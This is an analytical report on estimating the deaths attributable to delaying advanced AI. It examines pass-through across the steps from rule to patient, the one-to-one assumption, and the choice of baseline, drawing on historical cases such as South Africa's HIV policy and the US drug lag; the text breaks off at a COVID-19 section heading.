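# How many deaths can be attributed to a delay in advanced AI?

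## What is the claim that delaying AI costs lives?

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 165,000 a day. Many people who work on artificial intelligence expect advanced AI, meaning AI that can do the research work of the best human scientists, to lead to medicine that would prevent most of those deaths. If this is right, a law or company decision that delays advanced AI by a day seems to result in a day's worth of preventable deaths, and a five-year delay in five years' worth. People on both sides of the debate over slowing AI down accept some version of this argument, but they disagree about how many deaths a delay would cause and whether anything could justify them.

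### Who makes the claim

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the claim most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling the resulting deaths "a form of murder". His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He did not estimate the number of deaths or explain how advances in AI would reach patients. Someone who thinks that a regulator who delays AI fails to help the sick, rather than harming them, may reject the blame implied by "murder" but will still count the same deaths.

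Kelsey Piper, a journalist who favours slowing AI down, made the argument much more fully in *The Costs of Caution* (2023). She was replying to a man on Twitter who had asked supporters of a moratorium to think of terminally ill people who could not wait. Piper wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, and that sufficiently advanced medical technology could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. She argued that medicine has tens of thousands of able researchers but needs more, because every field has useful problems that nobody is working on. AI that could do everything those researchers do would end the shortage, because the computing power needed to train such a system is also enough to run a vast number of copies of it. Piper imagined hundreds of millions of artificial biomedical researchers, each better than the best humans at having ideas, designing experiments and dealing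 with bureaucracies. She concluded that someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should instead see a good chance of one within years of such AI.

Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted development to go more slowly, because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high.

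Others cite the same deaths to argue against delay. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, wrote that a decade of delay would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and age-related decline among people whom faster medical progress might have saved. In an earlier exchange, he had estimated about 680 million deaths from a ten-year pause. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by only one. An earlier post of his, *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, describes the usual argument for delay. Its supporters accept that waiting may shorten the lives of people now alive, but regard that loss as negligible compared with all the future generations that extinction would prevent. The number of deaths per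 year of delay matters a great deal to anyone who, like Barnett, gives those generations less weight.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have risky surgery. A patient who waits may find a more skilful surgeon, but may die of the disease first. Some opponents of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, have warned that everyone dies if anyone builds it. Bostrom replies that one could equally hold that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He counts 170,000 deaths a day without superintelligence, and includes the mortality of people now alive in a model of when to launch it.

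Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, takes the deaths seriously but still favors caution, as Piper does. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease for which a cure came just a few years later. In the same essay, he asked the industry to slow down. In November, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he had left biology for AI in 2014 because he expected AI to become the most effective way to speed up medicine. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but still wants a slower pace.

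### One patient and one treatment

All of these statements compare what happens with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened otherwise. The illness of Amodei's father is a good example because its dates and odds are available. Riccardo Amodei died in 2006 after a long fight with a rare disease, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). Within four years, a breakthrough turned the disease from 50% fatal to 95% curable.

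Suppose the treatment reached patients at the start of 2010. Before then, 50 of every 100 patients died, and afterwards 5 did. If the treatment killed nobody who would otherwise have lived, it would have saved 45 of the 50 who died without it. A patient who died in 2006 would therefore have had about a 90% chance of surviving if the treatment had been available in time. Nobody can know whether a particular patient would have been among the 45, so these counts describe groups of patients.

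The deaths attributed to a delay are those that occur with it and would not have occurred without it. Suppose the treatment had arrived two years later, in 2012. Riccardo Amodei's death would not count, because he would have died in 2006 either way. Of every 100 people who needed treatment in 2010 and 2011, 50 would have died with the delay and 5 without it, so the delay accounts for 45 deaths.

Suppose instead that faster research had produced the treatment five years earlier, in 2005. Compared with that history, his death very probably does count as a result of slow research. Getting the treatment only one year earlier would not have helped him. So the number of deaths attributed to a delay depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the delay. For advanced AI, the baseline has to include when the AI would have arrived if nobody had slowed it and what doctors and scientists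 would have achieved in the meantime.

### From a rule to a patient

With a single drug it is easy to say how late the treatment came. The claim about AI starts much further back, with a rule for software companies, and ends at a hospital bed. In between lie several steps:

1. A law, a treaty or a company's own decision slows AI developers.
2. Advanced AI arrives later than it would have.
3. Medical discoveries come later.
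4. Trials finish later, and regulators approve treatments later.
5. Treatments spread to patients later.
6. Deaths fall later.

Pass-through is the share of a delay in one step that carries over to a later step. In an invented example, AI-derived medicine, once fully in use, would prevent 30 million of the 60 million deaths that occur each year, and a rule sets developers back by five years. If treatments also reach patients five years late, multiplying 30 million by five gives 150 million deaths. But if developers make up one year after the rule ends, advanced AI arrives four years late, a pass-through of 0.8. If discoveries then come only three years late, the pass-through for that step is 0.75. If nothing changes after that, the pass-through from the rule to the patient is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so treatments come three years late and the total is 90 million deaths. A pass-through of zero at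 any step would bring the total to zero, and one above 1 would mean that the delay had grown.

A temporary rule against training larger models may delay advanced AI by less time than the rule lasts, because companies can keep improving their methods and buying chips, then move faster once it ends. The rule causes no delay if it restricts only a company that trails the leaders, or forbids something that nobody was about to do. The delay grows if the rule proves hard to repeal, or if research teams break up during the wait.

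How long the discoveries are delayed depends on which AI the rule holds back. In the discussion under Barnett's post, one commenter suggested speeding up beneficial tools such as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing the large language models behind chatbots. Some discoveries would then not have to wait. Someone replied that general-purpose AI agents, able to do many human jobs, will do far more for health than AlphaFold, so holding them back holds back most of the benefit.

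In the same reply, the commenter argued that better medical AI would not be enough without broad progress elsewhere. More spending on medical research in 1925, for example, would not have led to widespread MRI machines, because the scanners needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium, which research money alone would not have created. But if a treatment has to wait for an industry whose growth doesn't depend on AI, a short delay in AI may not delay the treatment at all. The treatment could also be delayed by longer than the AI was, if research funders had already cut back on ordinary research because they expected AI to do the job soon.

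How much of a delay carries through trials and approval also depends on its length. Suppose hospitals and regulators have no room for new drugs until a year after the first AI-designed ones would have been ready. A one-year delay in AI would then do no harm, because the drugs would have spent that year waiting anyway. A five-year delay would hold them up by four years. The pass-through is 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so no single figure works for delays of every length. Regulators might also use the extra time to prepare, which would reduce the delay to the drugs. Or a late drug might miss its place in a trial and lose more time than the original delay.

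If a treatment is approved in 2040 instead of 2035, the delay affects patients differently. Someone in a rich country whose doctor would have prescribed the drug on the day of approval waits the full five years longer. People in a country that cannot afford the treatment before 2050 wait until 2050 either way. In a place that builds clinics during the wait, treatment may spread faster once it comes, which makes up part of the lost time. With an infectious disease, the delay can grow instead, because the infection reaches more people in the meantime and health workers then have more cases to treat.

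The last step converts the length of the delay into a number of deaths. If a heart drug arrives three years late, the delay's death toll is the number of patients the drug would have saved from heart disease in those years, minus those who would have died of cancer or another cause in the same period anyway. In an ageing population, each year of delay affects more patients than the year before.

### What is being delayed

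People who quote death tolls for a five-year delay also do not always specify what is being delayed. One company may postpone a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, while its rivals carry on. A government may hold back the most capable models in its own country. Or many governments together may hold back advanced AI everywhere, which fits the simple multiplication best.

Proposals of all these sizes circulated in 2026, some from people with the power to act on them. In June, Anthropic raised the idea of a worldwide arrangement to slow or temporarily stop AI development, loosely modeled on missile treaties. The company said a pause would hold only if all the leading laboratories took part and showed credibly that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa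 doubted that the call was genuine. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Those tools would make it possible to slow development, but the request does not by itself delay it.

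Amodei's September essay goes further and proposes a three-step plan: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with his assessment, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that pacing does not mean halting training.

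Some proposals would halt the development of advanced AI. "Plan A", which a columnist at Semafor likened to a fairy tale, would pause it for a couple of years. The columnist also thought that existing AI could feed years of innovation even if work at the frontier stopped at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes to stop dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. The institute is a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The agreement would leave current, safe AI in use, so patients would wait longer for any treatments developed with more advanced AI but would still benefit from whatever scientists can find with existing systems.

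## When does an N-year delay cost exactly N years of deaths?

Multiplying the length of a delay by the number of preventable deaths per year gives the right toll if every medical benefit of advanced AI arrives later by exactly the length of the delay and nothing else changes. This report calls that condition the one-to-one assumption. Preventable deaths are the yearly deaths that AI-derived medicine would prevent once fully in use. People who do the multiplication rarely state the assumption. It is weaker than it may sound, because the cures don't have to come quickly or all at once, but it does require that nothing else change over five or ten years, which seems unlikely.

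### Barnett's 680 million

Barnett estimated the deaths from a ten-year pause by simply multiplying annual deaths by ten. He started from about 63 million deaths a year worldwide, expected to rise to around 74 million by 2035, and used 68 million as a typical figure for the period. This gives 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the people now alive.

Barnett was arguing with someone who favoured slowing AI down. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that AI had a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. A person alive today would then avoid a 1% chance of being killed by AI but face an 8.3% chance of dying during the pause. Barnett added that even with a two-year pause and the same safety benefit, the risk of dying while waiting would exceed the risk avoided. At his rate, 136 million people would die in those two years, about 1.7% of the world's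 population.

The estimate of 680 million deaths holds only if AI-enabled medicine could prevent every one of them, the delay makes that benefit arrive a full ten years later, and nothing else improves in the meantime.

Barnett states the first of these premises openly, but it is literally false, because some of the 68 million die in car crashes, murders and wars. The man he was arguing with, who was in his mid-twenties, later asked an AI research tool for his odds of dying in the next 20 years. It estimated 1.5% to 3%. Chronic illness, where he thought AI would help a lot, made up only 0.5 to 1 percentage point of that, and accidents and suicide made up most of the rest. But most people who die are older than he is, and disease and old age cause most deaths worldwide, so for the world as a whole the premise is exaggerated but not badly wrong.

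But small corrections to the premises multiply together. Suppose medicine could prevent only half of the deaths, and only 60% of the delay reached patients, as in the earlier example of a rule that delayed developers by five years and patients by three. The two-year pause would then cause about 41 million deaths (136 million × 0.5 × 0.6), or 0.5% of the world's population, and it would pass the test that Barnett said it would fail.

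### A sudden fall in the death rate

Bostrom's first timing models have the same structure but use yearly risks instead of yearly deaths. He assumes that without superintelligence, people now alive have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With superintelligence, rejuvenation medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that rate indefinitely would live another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

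In the version with a choice of dates, everyone faces a 1-in-40 risk of dying each year until the launch and a 1-in-1,400 risk each year afterward. If the launch comes N years later, everyone spends N more years at the higher risk. This one-to-one relationship is an assumption built into the model, which includes no way for patients to catch up or fall further behind.

Bostrom also includes a chance that the launch kills everybody, which shrinks as safety research continues. Setting that chance to zero isolates the effect of waiting. A person who waits a year has a 1-in-40 risk of losing 1,400 years, an expected loss of 35 years, and gains one year of ordinary life. Each year of delay therefore reduces each person's expected lifespan by about 34 years.

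However, these rates are a poor guide to the number of deaths. Among 8.2 billion people, a 1-in-40 risk would mean 205 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. He chose 1 in 40 because it gives the right average number of years left, but most people face a small risk for decades and then a large one. A model that spreads the risk evenly places many deaths too early, so it overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The lower rate is less misleading because it implies about 6 million deaths a year, which means superintelligence would prevent some 56 million of the present 62 million. That is close to Barnett's premise that AI-enabled medicine could prevent them all.

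Barnett has also cited the economist Charles Jones to argue that delay would make people now alive miss the medical benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) does give those benefits great weight. He asks how large a one-time risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. The answers are 4.9% and 1.9% in two of his cases, which differ in how quickly extra income loses its value to people. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the answers rise to 29% and 26.5%. They rise so much because extra income is worth less and less to people who are already rich, whereas longer lives are a benefit of the same kind as avoiding extinction.

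Halving a 1% death rate among 8.2 billion people would prevent 41 million deaths a year. Jones doesn't show that each year of delay would cause that many deaths, because he compares adopting AI immediately with never adopting it. In his conclusion he mentions, without developing the idea, that it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model, but these postpone only economic growth. Neither calculates how many people would die because of a delay.

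### Sliding the whole decline

No real technology cuts the death rate overnight. Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence may arrive gradually, and he expects his reasoning to carry over to more complicated cases. We can show exactly when his reasoning carries over for the number of deaths.

Let M(t) be the number of deaths in year t if nobody delays AI. Deaths stay at a high level, H, until the new medicine starts to work, then fall to a low level, L, and stay there. The fall can take a week or fifty years, and it can come in jumps. A delay of N years shifts the whole path N years later, so the number of deaths in year t becomes M(t − N).

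Now count the deaths in both histories over the same stretch of calendar years, starting before the first fall begins and ending after the second one is complete. The delayed history has N more years at the high level. It then goes through the same decline, with the same number of deaths in each year of it. Because it finishes the decline later, it has N fewer years at the low level before the count ends. The decline itself appears in both totals and cancels out, which leaves:

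extra deaths = N × H − N × L = N × (H − L)

So the toll is the length of the delay times the total fall in yearly deaths, whatever the shape of the fall.

The same result follows from taking treatments one at a time. If a heart drug that would save a million people a year comes five years late, five million more people die. This is true whether it would have been the first new drug or the last. Adding up the deaths across all treatments gives N times the number that the treatments would together prevent each year.

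The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, applies this reasoning to the value of humanity's whole future. He draws a curve of how good things are at each moment and asks what happens if all progress comes slightly earlier. The gain is approximately the time saved multiplied by the difference between the value at the end of the curve and the value today. What happens in between does not affect the gain. Ord notes that the same mathematics applies to delays, with the sign reversed. His result is approximate because the curve may be rising or falling at either end, whereas the formula for deaths is exact because H and L are constant.

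Ord also shows that the answer changes completely if the end of the curve moves too, because bringing progress forward then merely skips a stretch of life at today's level. Anyone counting deaths can make a similar mistake by adding up everyone who dies "before the cures are fully in use", since a delay moves the date on which that count ends. The count has to end on the same date with and without the delay. Suppose 60 million people die each year before the cures and 30 million afterwards. A five-year delay would appear to cause 5 × 60 = 300 million extra deaths, because the count without the delay stops five years too early and leaves out the 30 million people who still die in each of those years.

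### Two checks with the running example

The earlier invented case, in which a five-year delay causes 5 × (60 − 30) = 150 million deaths, can serve as a running example.

Suppose first that the new medicine reaches everyone immediately. Deaths then fall from 60 million to 30 million a year without the delay, but stay at 60 million for another five years with it. The difference is 30 million a year for five years, or 150 million deaths. After that, annual deaths are the same in both cases.

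If the rollout instead takes ten years, deaths without the delay fall by 3 million each year, from 57 million in the first year to 30 million in the tenth. With the delay, they stay at 60 million for five years, then fall by 3 million a year to 30 million. The gap is 3 million deaths in the first year and grows to 15 million by the fifth. It stays at 15 million through the tenth year, then shrinks to zero by the fifteenth. These gaps also add up to 150 million.

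A third case has ten years of trials before the same ten-year rollout, and no patient outside the trials benefits until the rollout starts. The table gives the extra deaths in millions, grouped by the number of years since the AI would have arrived without the delay.

| How the medicine reaches patients | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–15 | Years 16–20 | Years 21–25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
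| Overnight | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Ten-year rollout | 45 | 75 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Ten years of trials, then ten-year rollout | 0 | 0 | 45 | 75 | 30 | 150 |

### Why slow trials don't make delay cheaper

The last row of the table shows that, under the one-to-one assumption, a five-year delay in AI still causes 150 million deaths if the resulting drugs need ten years of trials. The deaths just happen later. The delay causes none in the first ten years, and for five of those years the AI already exists in both histories. But the trials start five years late, so they and everything after them finish five years late.

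Even without a long wait for trials, most of the deaths caused by a delay can come after it ends. With the ten-year rollout, 45 million of the 150 million deaths occur during the five-year delay. The other 105 million occur after the AI arrives, because treatments still reach patients five years later than they would have.

If slow trials spread the fall in deaths over a ten-year rollout, 135 million more people die than if the fall happened overnight. Those people would die whether or not anyone delayed the AI, so their deaths aren't attributed to the delay. A government that sped up the rollout would save many people, but a five-year delay would still cause 150 million deaths.

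The argument does assume that the trials are held up by the wait for AI, rather than by limited capacity at hospitals and regulators, as in an earlier example.

One might still give less weight to deaths in the distant future, although discounting them doesn't change how many people die. The effect depends on the discount rate. In a rough estimate of the value of research spending, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving ignores the lag before research raises productivity because, at a discount rate of 0.2% a year, even a 50-year lag would lower the estimate by only about 10%. At the 3% rate Bostrom uses as his medium case, a ten-year wait would reduce the weight of a death by about a quarter.

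### What breaks the result

#### A decline with a different shape

Suppose hospitals and governments use the five years of delay to prepare, and the rollout then takes five years instead of ten, so it finishes on the same date as it would have without the delay. The first patients get their treatment five years late, but the last get it on time. The benefits come 2.5 years late on average, so the toll is 2.5 × 30 million = 75 million deaths, half of what the formula gives. If the delay instead lengthened the rollout to 15 years, the last benefits would come ten years late and the average would be 7.5 years, for a toll of 225 million.

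In all of these cases, the death toll is the number of preventable deaths per year multiplied by the average delay in treatments, weighted by the deaths each one prevents per year. Under the one-to-one assumption, every treatment arrives exactly N years late, so the average is N. Otherwise, some treatments may arrive on time and others very late, so the length of the AI delay alone doesn't determine the average.

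#### A death rate that moves by itself

The formula also requires H to stay constant until the new medicine arrives. If ordinary medicine improves during the delay, the AI-derived medicine has fewer people left to save. In the overnight version of the running example, suppose that ordinary progress lowers deaths by a million each year, from 59 million in the first year of the delay to 55 million in the fifth, and that the AI-derived medicine would still bring them down to 30 million a year whenever it arrived. The extra deaths are then 29, 28, 27, 26 and 25 million, a total of 135 million. Bostrom lets the death rate change before the launch in some of his later models. How far it would fall depends on how much medicine would improve without the delayed AI.

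An ageing population, by contrast, raises the toll. Annual deaths rise as the population ages, whether or not AI arrives, so the toll depends on which years the delay affects. Barnett averaged deaths over roughly the coming decade, which is correct if the pause delays medicine that would otherwise work almost immediately. If the medicine would have come in 2035 and the pause moves it to 2045, he should use the deaths between those dates instead. If annual deaths kept rising by about 1.1 million a year, the pace he cites, they would average about 80 million over that decade, and the toll would be nearly 800 million. A slow rollout is also no longer neutral. It makes the delay worse by moving the harm into years when there are more deaths to prevent.

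#### Deaths that AI causes

L includes everyone who dies after advanced AI arrives, even those killed by technology that the AI made possible. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2023) worries that faster science could soon let more people engineer deadly viruses. Leaving aside the collapse of civilisation, he estimates that the benefits of science would outweigh the harm if such dangers raised yearly mortality by less than about 0.15% of the population. He considers the best forecasts to be well below that.

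Each year, 0.15% of 8.2 billion people is about 12 million deaths. If advanced AI brought new dangers on that scale in the running example, deaths would settle at 42 million a year instead of 30 million. A five-year delay would then cause 5 × 18 million = 90 million extra deaths, because it would postpone the harm as well as the cures.

A single disaster, by contrast, adds nothing to the toll if the delay only changes its date. If the arrival of AI set off one epidemic that killed 50 million people and then ended, 50 million would die with or without the delay. Those deaths affect the toll only if the delay changes the path's shape by making the epidemic less likely or less deadly, as people who want to slow AI down for safety hope it will.

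#### Counting only people alive today

Barnett compares his 680 million deaths with the number of people now alive, but some of those who would die during a ten-year pause have not been born yet. This matters little over ten years but a great deal over several decades, because the group of people alive today keeps shrinking.

Bostrom considers only people who already exist. At his annual death risk of 1 in 40, 39% of them would die during a 20-year delay. Multiplying the annual risk by 20 would give 50%, but fewer people remain at risk each year as others die. If the new medicine would have taken 20 years to reach patients anyway, a further five-year delay could harm only the 61% still alive by then.

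Slow trials and slow rollout reduce the number of deaths attributable to a delay among people alive today, because many of those whom faster medicine could have saved die before it arrives, with or without the delay. Clancy makes a similar allowance in his thought experiment about a one-year pause in science. In his model, health improves only after a lag, and people already alive benefit for only part of their lives.

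#### Deaths that return later

A prevented death is a postponed one, so deaths may not stay at the low level. For example, if a drug that gives each patient exactly ten more years comes in 2040 instead of 2035, the patients who miss it die between 2035 and 2039 rather than between 2045 and 2049. Counting deaths to the end of 2044 gives the full toll of the delay, but counting to the end of 2049 gives no extra deaths, even though each of those patients lost ten years of life. N × (H − L) is therefore the number of extra deaths up to a date that must come before the postponed deaths begin.

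For the same reason, the number of deaths is a poor guide to the years of life at stake. Barnett justified comparing deaths from old age with deaths in war by assuming that AI would greatly lengthen human lives. Bostrom also considers a modest case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 years left instead of 40. With the risk of catastrophe again set to zero, each person loses half a year of expected life from a year of delay, compared with 34 years in his main case. A year of delay in the main case involves about three times as many preventable deaths as in the modest case, but 68 times as many lost years of life.

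## Compared with what are the deaths counted?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a delay, so anyone counting the deaths has to choose a baseline first. For one class of heart drugs, published estimates of the deaths caused by slow approval in the United States range from about 4,000 to 119,000, largely because people measured the delay from different starting points.

Researchers have counted the deaths from several real delays in medicine. The drugs and vaccines already existed, so there were records to work from, and often another country had introduced them sooner. There is much less evidence for counting the deaths from a delay in AI.

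### Late HIV treatment in South Africa

In 1999, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, announced that his government would not provide zidovudine, an antiretroviral drug that holds back HIV, because he considered it toxic. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. His government restricted nevirapine, another antiretroviral, which donors had offered for free. It also obstructed grants from the Global Fund, an international body that pays for treatment. By 2005, almost 900 South Africans were dying of AIDS every day.

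In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) estimated how many people died because of these decisions between 2000 and 2005. For each year, they took the number of AIDS deaths and the share of patients who received the drugs, both mainly from UN agency records. They then had to decide what share could have received the drugs.

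They based this on how quickly drug prices fell, how much international money became available, and what happened in Botswana and Namibia. Both neighbours had epidemics similar in scale to South Africa's and similar resources per head. Botswana launched a national programme in December 2001 and was treating 85% of those in need by 2005, while Namibia reached 71%. Chigwedere and colleagues more cautiously supposed that South Africa could have treated 5% of patients in 2000 and raised the share in steps to 50% in 2005. This caution seems sensible, since both neighbours are far smaller countries.

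The deaths attributed to the government's policy are the gap between the two shares, multiplied by the number of AIDS deaths.

| Year | AIDS deaths | Share treated | Share South Africa could have treated | Deaths attributed to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
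| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |
| Total | | | | 334,300 |

Treatment would have given each of these patients 6.7 more years on average, for a total of 2.2 million years of life. This estimate is low because it assumes that patients start treatment late and get only the cheapest combination of drugs. The 334,300 people would all have lived longer with treatment, but some of those treated in 2000 would still have died before the count stopped at the end of 2005.

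Babies who caught HIV from their mothers, about 60,000 a year, are counted separately. In a trial, a single dose of nevirapine for mother and child cut transmission by 47%. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that a programme could have reached 55% of infected pregnant women by 2005, whereas the real one reached less than 30%. By their estimate, the larger programme would have prevented about 35,000 infections in babies over the six years, each of which meant 45 lost years of life. This adds 1.6 million years, bringing the total to 3.8 million years of life lost.

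The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 50% coverage. If South Africa could have reached only 40%, the estimate falls to 226,800 deaths, and if it could have matched Namibia, it rises to 503,300. Different assumptions about how well the drugs work change only the years of life lost, not the number of deaths.

The economist Nicoli Nattrass compared South Africa with one of its own provinces, the Western Cape, which had defied national policy and provided the drugs. According to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, Nattrass calculated that using the drugs at the Western Cape's rate across the whole country would have prevented 343,000 deaths. AIDSTruth, a website that campaigned against AIDS denial, treats the two estimates as confirming each other, but Nattrass's covers nine years, from 1999 to 2007, and the other covers six, so they agree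 less closely than they seem to. Still, two quite different baselines gave totals in the hundreds of thousands.

The table also shows how long the delay was. South Africa reached 23% coverage in 2005, nearly three years later than on the alternative path, and it had not caught up when the count ended. If it had stayed three years behind and the alternative path had stayed at 50%, South Africa's coverage would have been 30% in 2006, 40% in 2007 and 50% in 2008. At 320,000 deaths a year, the gaps of 20 percentage points in 2006 and 10 in 2007 would have added another 96,000 deaths. Chigwedere and colleagues stopped at 2005 because they did not want to speculate about future policy.

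This is about as well supported as a baseline can be. The drugs existed, trials had shown that they worked, and two comparable countries did better than the baseline assumed for South Africa.

### Slow drug approval in the United States

Since 1962, drug makers in the United States have had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Fewer new drugs appeared after that, and many came into use abroad first. Critics called this the drug lag and tried to estimate the harm it did.

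The economist Sam Peltzman used the years before the law as his baseline. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), he estimated that 41 new drugs a year would have appeared if earlier trends had continued, compared with the 16 that did. He concluded that the law harmed consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases. Converting this harm from money into deaths would be difficult. Mulligan points out that it is hard to know which diseases the 25 missing drugs a year would have treated, because they were never made.

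Peltzman may also have blamed the law for too much of the decline in new drugs. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, objected that the decline began some months before the law took effect and that other countries saw a similar one. Drug companies may have voluntarily become more careful after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies worldwide. Peltzman had a partial answer, because he found that new drugs in the United States fell by 54% relative to those in Britain. Most of the fall therefore remains after removing any decline the two countries shared.

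The pharmacologist William Wardell also compared the United States with Britain. His *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979) covered nine areas of medicine over the previous 17 years. Three to four times as many drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many had reached Britain first. British doctors were already prescribing these drugs, so American patients could have had them sooner, at least when the makers wanted to sell them in America.

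#### Gieringer's count

Gieringer wanted to make FDA approval optional, and he tried to count the deaths from drug delays. He asked medical experts how much of the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs, mainly for high blood pressure and stroke. Their answers added up to between 50 and 102 fewer deaths a year for every 100,000 people, or between 100,000 and 204,000 a year in a population of about 200 million. He then made the one-to-one assumption that if every one of those drugs had arrived a year later, between 100,000 and 204,000 more people would have died over the 27 years. This is between 37,000 and 76,000 per decade. Leaving out tuberculosis, whose main drugs came before 1950, lowers the bottom of that range to 32,000.

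The FDA was then taking 8 to 19 months to approve an important new drug. Gieringer multiplied by those times to get an estimate of 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost per decade.

He recognised that the assumption might make the figure too high. Drugs for high blood pressure went largely unused for more than ten years after the FDA approved the first of them, until a public education campaign changed this. If the campaign would have happened at the same time regardless, earlier approval would have saved fewer people. On the other hand, his figure leaves out drugs that the rules kept off the market entirely.

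Gieringer counted the whole approval time as delay, which compares the FDA with an agency that approves drugs on the day it receives the application, and no country had such an agency. A government study had found that approval was 6 to 18 months faster in four out of five foreign countries than in the United States. If only this difference counts as delay, the range becomes 16,000 to 114,000 lives per decade. The more realistic baseline makes little difference here, but only because American approval had been so much slower than approval elsewhere.

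#### One delay, counted three ways

In November 1981, the FDA approved timolol, one of the heart drugs known as beta blockers, for preventing second heart attacks. The FDA estimated that this use could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. The trial that proved the benefit had appeared seven months earlier, and Gieringer calculated that 4,000 to 5,800 people who could have lived died in those seven months. But evidence that beta blockers prevent second heart attacks existed as early as 1974. If the delay began then, it lasted seven years and led to 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. The pharmacologist Louis Lasagna estimated that a seven-year delay led to 119,000 deaths, according to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress*. That is 17,000 deaths a year, well above the FDA's estimate.

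The seven-month baseline is feasible, because it requires only a quick decision on a finished trial. For the seven-year baseline, the FDA would have had to accept the weaker evidence available in 1974, and makers would have had to apply for approval based on it. American doctors could also have prescribed propranolol, an older beta blocker on sale since 1968, but the FDA had not approved it for this purpose and most doctors were reluctant to use it that way. Some of the deaths may therefore have been due more to doctors' caution than to the approval date.

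#### Harmful drugs

Slow drug approval also keeps some harmful drugs from patients, and a count of the deaths it causes has to subtract the people this saves. The FDA was still considering thalidomide when news of the birth defects came from West Germany in 1961. Gieringer estimated that approval would have added 10,000 to 19,000 American victims. To estimate the overall benefit of strict approval, he compared drug accidents in the United States with those in other developed countries. At the other countries' rate, the United States would have had about 1,000 more deaths and 8,000 more disabling injuries over thirty years. He put the benefit at 5,000 casualties avoided per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case, far below his estimate of the lives lost to delay.

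This comparison probably understates what regulation prevents, because the other countries had drug regulators too. It also can't include the bad drugs that companies abandon because they expect the FDA to reject them. Still, it would take many such drugs to close the gap. Mulligan also reports later evidence from the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues, who found that faster approval after a 1992 reform brought large benefits to patients with little loss of safety.

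The beta blocker practolol shows how hard it can be to weigh a drug's benefits against its harms. FDA officials had cited it as a dangerous drug that Americans were lucky to have avoided. Wardell replied that the best use of it in heart attack patients would save at least 10,000 American lives a year. But Britain had withdrawn it in December 1975 because some patients developed a syndrome that included a dangerous thickening of the lining of the abdomen. *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction* covers 201 reported cases of this thickening. Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, call practolol the first British drug disaster after thalidomide.

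Even so, 10,000 lives a year would far outweigh the known harm. But Wardell's number is for the best possible use of practolol, which its maker never submitted to the FDA, so a faster FDA would not have saved those people. Wardell also compared practolol with no beta blocker at all, although propranolol was already on the American market.

### The timing of COVID-19 vaccination

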